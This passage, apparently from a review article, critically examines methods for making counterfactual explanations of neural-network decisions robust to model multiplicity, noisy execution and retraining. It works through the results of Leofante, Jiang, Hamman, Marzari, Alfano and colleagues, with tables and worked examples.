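| 2 | 100 | 98 (98%) | 50 (50%) |
| 3 | 150 | 100 (66.7%) | 51 (34%) |
| 4 | 200 | 149 (74.5%) | 51 (25.5%) |
| 5 | 250 | 198 (79.2%) | 49 (19.6%) |

The share of counterfactuals that survive falls from 50% to 19.6% as more networks join the set, but the number that survive stays near 50, which is the number one network contributes. This would happen if one network were stricter than the rest, so that counterfactuals made for it satisfied all the others, while those made for the others failed on it. With Wachter and colleagues' method, the number of failures instead stays near 50 once there are three networks, as if nearly all of them came from the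 explanations for a single network.

The counts can't confirm either reading. If the counts are right, the percentages depend heavily on one or two training runs, and other seeds might give quite different results. Even so, advice often failed to carry over between equally accurate networks.

The MILP method rules out such failures by construction. Leofante and colleagues tested it on German Credit, a diabetes dataset and no2, which concerns air pollution. Every network had two hidden layers of ten nodes. They measured Manhattan distance and used Van Looveren and Klaise's method, applied to a single network, as the baseline.

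| Dataset | Average accuracy | Inputs solved, 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 networks | Distance, 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 networks | Baseline distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% | 50 / 50 / 50 / 50 | 0.35 / 0.36 / 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 72% | 50 / 50 / 50 / 50 | 0.90 / 1.03 / 1.07 / 1.09 | 0.77 |
| no2 | 52% | 41 / 29 / 22 / 22 | 0.37 / 0.48 / 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.20 |

The method succeeded on every input in the experiments. Because the method is exact, this result reflects the networks more than the skill of the search. For each input, some point satisfied all the networks, and the solver had time to find it.

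Leofante and colleagues describe the extra distance as "a slight increase in cost". With five networks, the distance is nearly three times the baseline on no2 and about 40% greater on diabetes. On German Credit the robust points are closer than the baseline, so the baseline can't be the true minimum, because a point that satisfies five networks can't be closer than the nearest point that satisfies one of them. The robust distances are exact optima, while the baseline comes from a heuristic that overshoots, so the comparison tends to understate how much distance robustness adds. Running the same MILP with a single network would have given the right baseline.

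The no2 averages for two and for five networks also cover different inputs, because the method applies only to inputs on which all the networks agree, and Leofante and colleagues found fewer than 50 such inputs. Some of the rise from 0.37 to 0.57 may come from this selection, since inputs on which more networks agree probably lie further from the boundaries. The networks are also only 52% accurate on a task with two answers, barely better than chance, so it is hard to see what a counterfactual would explain about air pollution.

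German Credit has a different weakness, in that almost half the counterfactuals would have sent people towards combinations of features that are rare among real applicants. Leofante and colleagues scored each counterfactual +1 if it resembled the data around it and −1 if it was an outlier. The average on German Credit was 0.04, so about 26 of the 50 counterfactuals looked typical and 24 did not. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that a better strategy may exist for this dataset. On diabetes the average was between 0.72 and 0.80, or 43 to 45 typical counterfactuals out of 50, and on no2 all of them looked typical.

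The experiments did not measure noise radii. These are probably tiny, because the nearest point that all the networks accept lies at the edge of what at least one of them accepts.

To test scale, the researchers trained 50 networks on German Credit and generated 30 counterfactuals for each set size from 5 to 50 networks. With all 50 networks, a counterfactual took about 12 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. Together these networks have 1,000 ReLU nodes, over three times as many as the collision-avoidance network on which one of Katz and colleagues' checks took more than ten hours. The number of nodes is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The credit networks are shallow and connected only by their shared input.

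The networks in each set differed only in their random seed. Leofante and colleagues left experiments on a wider range of models to future work, although their second theorem covers networks of different shapes. Leofante notes in the tutorial on robust explanations that the method also needs a list of models to start from.

### Larger networks

Networks with 20 hidden nodes may be adequate for a table of loan applications, but not for photographs. The best recent evidence on scale comes from a related kind of explanation, a set of input features whose values are proven to guarantee the network's decision as long as the other features stay within a stated range. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) produced meaningful explanations of this kind for networks with hundreds of thousands of non-linear activations, such as ReLUs.

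Proving that a set of features is sufficient takes the same kind of query as certifying advice, with a box of zero width for the fixed features, so the result is encouraging for certificates on large networks. But it does not show that anyone can find the nearest counterfactual on a network of that size, or that the proved radii would be large enough to be useful.

At such sizes a verifier may return neither a proof nor a counterexample. De Palma and colleagues account for this in their definition of an explanation. Something similar would help with noise radii. A program could report both the largest δ it has proved and the smallest at which it has found a failure. If those were 0.03 and 0.05, a user would know that the range between them is undecided. With only the lower figure, a user couldn't tell whether the network is fragile or the verifier ran out of time.

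### Agents and people

Leofante and Lomuscio present their work as a contribution to human-neural multi-agent systems, but each "agent" in the AAMAS experiments is a single classifier, and no person takes part. The full EUMAS version has the same two case studies, according to their abstract. Leofante's tutorial presents the method as a local robustness check, without agents.

So far the multi-agent framing has motivated the work more than it has shaped its methods. It draws attention to the person who has to carry out the advice, who is the source of noisy execution. A property that needed several agents would involve their interaction over time, for example that an applicant who follows each round of advice to within δ will get the loan after at most three attempts. Lomuscio's work on temporal logic deals with properties of that general form, but the explanation experiments do not test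 one.

The AAMAS abstract lists user studies as future work. Leofante and Lomuscio argue that fragile explanations reduce people's trust in the network, which is plausible, but their experiments test only networks. A user study could also help set δ, because choosing a radius requires knowing how far people miss the recommended values, and for which features. An applicant can usually request exactly £10,000, but reducing a card balance by exactly £1,200 by a certain date is much harder. Using a single δ for both treats them as equally error-prone.

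## Guarantees when a model is retrained or models disagree

A lender that has retrained its network must decide whether to honour its old advice. Jiang and colleagues point out that withdrawing it may leave the lender liable for conflicting statements. The lender could avoid this choice by giving only advice that will still lead to approval under the next network. But that network doesn't exist when the advice is given, so any guarantee has to assume something about how it will differ from the current one.

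Leofante's work on this problem, done without Lomuscio, uses the same verification ideas as the work on noise but applies them to uncertainty in the network's weights.

### Limiting how far each weight can move

Jiang, Leofante, Rago and Toni assume that retraining keeps the architecture and moves no parameter by more than a limit ε. They replace each weight $w$ with the interval from $w - ε$ to $w + ε$, and do the same for the constants that the nodes add. An application then produces a range of scores. If the lowest score is on the accepting side, every network within the limit accepts the application. They call a counterfactual that meets this condition Δ-robust, where Δ is the set of permitted shifts.

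Their example is a single unit with the score $-x_1 + x_2$, which accepts if the score is at least 0. It refuses an applicant at (0.7, 0.5), where the score is −0.2, and accepts the counterfactual (0.7, 0.7), where it is exactly 0. Now let each weight move by up to 0.1. The lowest possible score at the counterfactual is

$$-1.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = -0.14,$$

so some permitted shifts lead to a refusal. At (0.7, 0.86) the lowest score is −0.77 + 0.774 = 0.004, and every permitted unit accepts. The second feature now has to rise by 0.36 instead of 0.2.

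In a linear model, noise of up to δ in each feature can lower the score by up to δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, while a shift of up to ε in each weight can lower it by up to ε times the sum of the features' absolute values. Jiang and colleagues note this symmetry and say that feeding an interval of inputs to a fixed network would test robustness to noisy execution.

For a whole network, they adapt the usual MILP encoding, for which they cite a 2017 paper by Lomuscio and Maganti, so that each node's incoming sum can take any value between those given by its lowest and highest weights. A solver then finds the lowest final score. An optional second check tests whether every permitted network still refuses the original application. If one of them would accept it, the applicant is not harmed, but there is no refusal by that network for the counterfactual to explain.

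The test is safe, but it can reject advice that would still work after retraining. A failed test means some permitted network rejects the application, but retraining may never produce that network. In the example, the lowest score at (0.7, 0.8) is −0.77 + 0.72 = −0.05, so the point fails. Yet if the two weights moved independently and at random within the limit, about 94% of the resulting units would accept it. The test is even stricter if the limit applies to the total movement of all the parameters, because the intervals then include networks that exceed the limit.

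### What the proof costs in distance

Jiang and colleagues tested small networks, with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 nodes, on four datasets about income, reoffending and credit. At ε = 0.02, no counterfactual from a gradient method like that of Wachter and colleagues passed the test, nor did any from an exact search for the nearest counterfactual. The method of Van Looveren and Klaise had pass rates of 0% to 6.6%. A method that returns actual training records did best, with pass rates of 0% to 22%.

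To produce robust advice, the program generates a counterfactual, tests it, and allows a greater distance if the test fails. The table compares the results with the nearest counterfactuals. "Survival" is the share of checks against 15 retrained networks in which the advice still worked.

| Dataset | Nearest: distance | Nearest: survival | Proved for ε = 0.02: distance | Proved for ε = 0.02: survival | Proved for a larger ε: distance |
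|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.009 | 48.5% | 0.021 | 100% | 0.051 (ε = 0.061) |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.019 | 25.6% | 0.035 | 99.8% | 0.096 (ε = 0.079) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.016 | 63.3% | 0.022 | 100% | 0.032 (ε = 0.091) |
| HELOC | 0.014 | 22% | 0.031 | 100% | 0.049 (ε = 0.04) |

Protection up to 0.02 made the advice between 38% and 133% more distant than the nearest counterfactual, and the larger limits made it two to nearly six times as distant. These distances are still small next to those of ROAR, an earlier method by Upadhyay and colleagues for the same kind of shift. Almost all of ROAR's counterfactuals passed the test at 0.02, but their average distances ranged from 0.2 to 0.88.

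The survival rates are measurements, and the proofs don't account for all of them. Jiang and colleagues chose 0.02 by retraining networks from scratch and taking the smallest limit that made every counterfactual in a validation set survive. They acknowledge that retraining from scratch can move the parameters by any amount. In the COMPAS row, all the advice had a proof for shifts up to 0.02, yet some of it failed, so at least one retrained network must have shifted by more than that.

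The larger limits have a firmer basis. They come from fine-tuning the existing network on 10% of the new data and measuring how far its parameters moved, averaged over five runs. Fine-tuning is the best case for the interval method, because a bank that only fine-tunes its network can measure the movement. It could even keep every parameter within its interval, and then every earlier certificate would remain valid.

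Robust counterfactuals may not resemble real data. On HELOC, those proved robust for the larger limit had an average outlier score of 3.0, while a typical score for the data is about 1. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, which searches the training data for the nearest record that passes the robustness test and is guaranteed to find one if it exists. This lowered the HELOC score to 1.1, but it tripled the distance from the original input and increased the time to generate 20 counterfactuals from 19 seconds to 11 minutes.

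### Judging a new model by its outputs

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, object that a limit on parameter change is the wrong measure, because a network's parameters can change greatly while its predictions on realistic data barely change. For instance, swapping two hidden nodes together with all their connections changes the list of parameters without affecting any decision.

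They instead define a "naturally-occurring" model change by its effect on outputs. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the favourable class that the current network computes, and let $M(x)$ be the same probability for the updated network, which they treat as random. At every input, the average of $M(x)$ must equal $m(x)$. On realistic inputs, $M(x)$ must also vary little around that average. The same limit on how fast outputs can change between neighbouring inputs must hold for all of these networks.

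Their measure of robustness, stability, uses $k$ points $x_1, \dots, x_k$ drawn at random around the counterfactual $x$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(m(x_i) - \gamma_x \lVert x - x_i \rVert\big).$$

Here $\gamma_x$ limits how fast the network's output can change near $x$. Stability is high if the network also gives high scores to the neighbours of $x$ and its output changes slowly there. Hamman and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with high enough stability will, with high probability, remain valid after a naturally occurring change. The probability is over the random draw of the updated network and of the neighbouring points, so the guarantee does not cover an update designed to invalidate the counterfactual. They also prove that for any counterfactual, there is a network very similar to the old one that gives exactly that point the unfavourable outcome.

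The condition on averages is hard to meet. For example, a bank that retrains after a wave of defaults expects the new network to be stricter, and a lower average output violates the condition. Also, $\gamma_x$ is often unknown, so their programs replace the second term with the observed difference $|m(x) - m(x_i)|$, but the theorem is about the original measure, not this modified one.

The method nevertheless does well in practice, even in a benchmark by its competitors, Jiang and colleagues. Its counterfactuals remained valid in 98.7% to 100% of the checks against retrained networks, although only 20% to 92% of them passed the interval test at 0.02. They were also fairly typical of the data. But they lay 1.1 to 2.5 times as far from the applicant as the counterfactuals proved robust at 0.02, which remained valid just as often.

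### Sampling the permitted shifts

Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, keep the limit on parameters but give up the exact proof. The article expands a 2024 conference paper by the same four researchers. They prove that deciding whether some permitted shift defeats a counterfactual is NP-complete. Deciding whether none does is therefore coNP-complete, as it is for noise. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network in which choosing weights corresponds to assigning true and false values. The network's output falls below ½ only if the chosen weights correspond to a solution of the formula.

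Their alternative is to draw networks at random from within the limit and run the counterfactual through each. Suppose 1,378 networks all accept it. If more than 0.5% of the networks within the limit refused it, the chance of no refusals in the sample would be below $0.995^{1378}$, or about 0.001. So with 99.9% confidence, the counterfactual stays valid for at least 99.5% of the networks within the limit.

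The 99.5% is a share of the permitted shifts, weighted by how often the sampling draws them, and the 99.9% is the level of confidence in the sample. Neither is the chance that the advice will still hold after the bank next retrains its model, because training does not pick parameters at random from a set of intervals.

This matters more as the number of parameters grows. Suppose a linear model has a hundred features, all equal to 0.5, and each weight can move by up to 0.1. The worst shift lowers the score by 5. If the weights move independently, most of the changes cancel out, and fewer than one shift in 3,000 lowers the score by more than 1. A sampling test can therefore approve advice with a fifth of the margin that a proof requires. That smaller margin is reasonable if retraining changes the weights independently. If new data push many weights in the same direction, drops of more than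 1 may no longer be rare, and only the proof covers them.

A binary search finds the largest limit that passes the sampling test. On three datasets, these limits averaged 0.15 to 0.21, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for exact proofs about the same counterfactuals. Weaker guarantees inflate the limit. On the diabetes data, it rose to 2.46 when Marzari and colleagues required only 60% confidence that a counterfactual stays valid under at least 60% of the shifts, which takes just two sampled networks to establish.

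They also generated 50 counterfactuals per dataset with each test and then retrained the networks on additional data. The last column shows the largest parameter change from this retraining.

| Dataset | Distance: exact proof | Distance: sampling | Survival: exact proof | Survival: sampling | Limit for the proof | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.212 | 0.072 | 100% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
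| no2 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 100% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Small business loans | 0.018 | 0.009 | 100% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.031 | 0.028 | 100% | 94% | 0.05 | 1.28 |

Sampling gave closer advice on every dataset, but three in 50 pieces of its advice failed on German Credit. Marzari and colleagues conclude that worst-case proofs may be too strict in practice, and the distances support this. But retraining changed the models by more than the proof allows on all four datasets, and by 25 times the limit on German Credit. The proof therefore did not guarantee that the proved advice would survive retraining, and it survived either by luck or because of its extra margin.

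The strongest argument for sampling is that it scales. It only runs the networks, so a MILP doesn't need to be able to represent them. Marzari and colleagues applied it to TabNet, an attention-based architecture for tables, with about 31,000 to 41,000 parameters, and obtained certified counterfactuals in 5 to 11 seconds on average. The simple networks in their comparison had at most 371 parameters. In a further test, running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, up to 126,000.

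They also prove that bounded shifts need not be naturally occurring, and vice versa, so a guarantee for one kind of change does not carry over to the other. Their experiments on this point are less convincing. On credit data with ε = 0.05, a test found a statistically significant change in average output for 90% of the counterfactuals, but the average difference was only 0.008. With 1,000 sampled networks, such a test will detect differences too small to affect many decisions.

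### Applicants on whom the models disagree

The 2023 definition of robustness across several models leaves out applicants on whom the models disagree. If two models refuse an applicant and a third accepts, a bank could take a majority vote and refuse, but it would still need to find advice that works for the two models that refused.

Jiang and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong in their paper on argumentative ensembling. Models 1, 2 and 3 reject an applicant, while models 4 and 5 accept. Each rejecting model has its own counterfactual, but model 2 rejects the ones made for models 1 and 3, and model 1 rejects the one made for model 2. If the bank gives the applicant all three counterfactuals, each will fail on at least one of the rejecting models, and the bank can't keep only those that work on all three models because there are none.

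Their solution selects models and counterfactuals together. It uses computational argumentation, a family of methods for reasoning with conflicting information, in which arguments can attack or support one another. The models and counterfactuals are the arguments, and the method looks for a set that has no internal conflict and can defend itself against outside attacks. The selected models must agree about the applicant, every selected counterfactual must work on all of them, and the set may include a model only if it also includes that model's counterfactual. In the example, models 1 and 3 and their two counterfactuals satisfy these conditions, so the method excludes model 2.

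The method guarantees valid advice but does not always follow the majority of models. If the counterfactuals for models 4 and 5 also work on each other's model, those two form an equally large set that accepts the applicant. The search for consistent explanations can thus affect the decision, which a bank may find hard to defend to its regulator. Users can state preferences between models, for instance for a fairer one over a slightly more accurate one. Jiang and colleagues report that the method reduces accuracy only slightly.

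Alfano and colleagues distinguish degrees of support for a counterfactual and leave the decision alone. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025), three models refuse a loan. Asking for less than £10,000 would change one model's decision, and a term of more than ten years would change all three decisions. The longer term is a "∀∀" counterfactual because all the models agree on the original application and all of them reverse their decision. The 2023 method computes this kind. The smaller loan is only "∀∃" because all the models agree at first but only some reverse their decision.

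If the models initially disagree, the definitions that begin with "∃" apply. They require only that some group of models agree about the applicant and change their decision. This condition is very weak because a group can be a single model. Alfano and colleagues therefore also count the groups, including the empty one, whose members agree on the original application and all reverse their decision. When all three models initially refuse, this count is 8 for the longer term and 2 for the smaller loan.

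The count has a weakness when the models disagree, because it includes reversals in either direction. Suppose that the third model accepts the original application but would refuse the smaller loan. The smaller loan now scores 3 and the longer term scores 4, so they look almost equally good, even though the 3 includes a group consisting of the third model, whose reversal hurts the applicant. Someone who wants the loan should therefore count only the models that change from refusal to acceptance.

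A counterfactual that fewer models support can still be worth having if it requires a smaller change. In a medical example, three clinicians' models all use past cases to judge that a patient is in poor health. Disregarding two of those cases would reverse all three judgements, while disregarding only one would reverse two. For the argumentation models in the paper, a computer can find such "∀" and "∃" counterfactuals in polynomial time. For neural networks, the search is NP-complete even with a single ReLU network.
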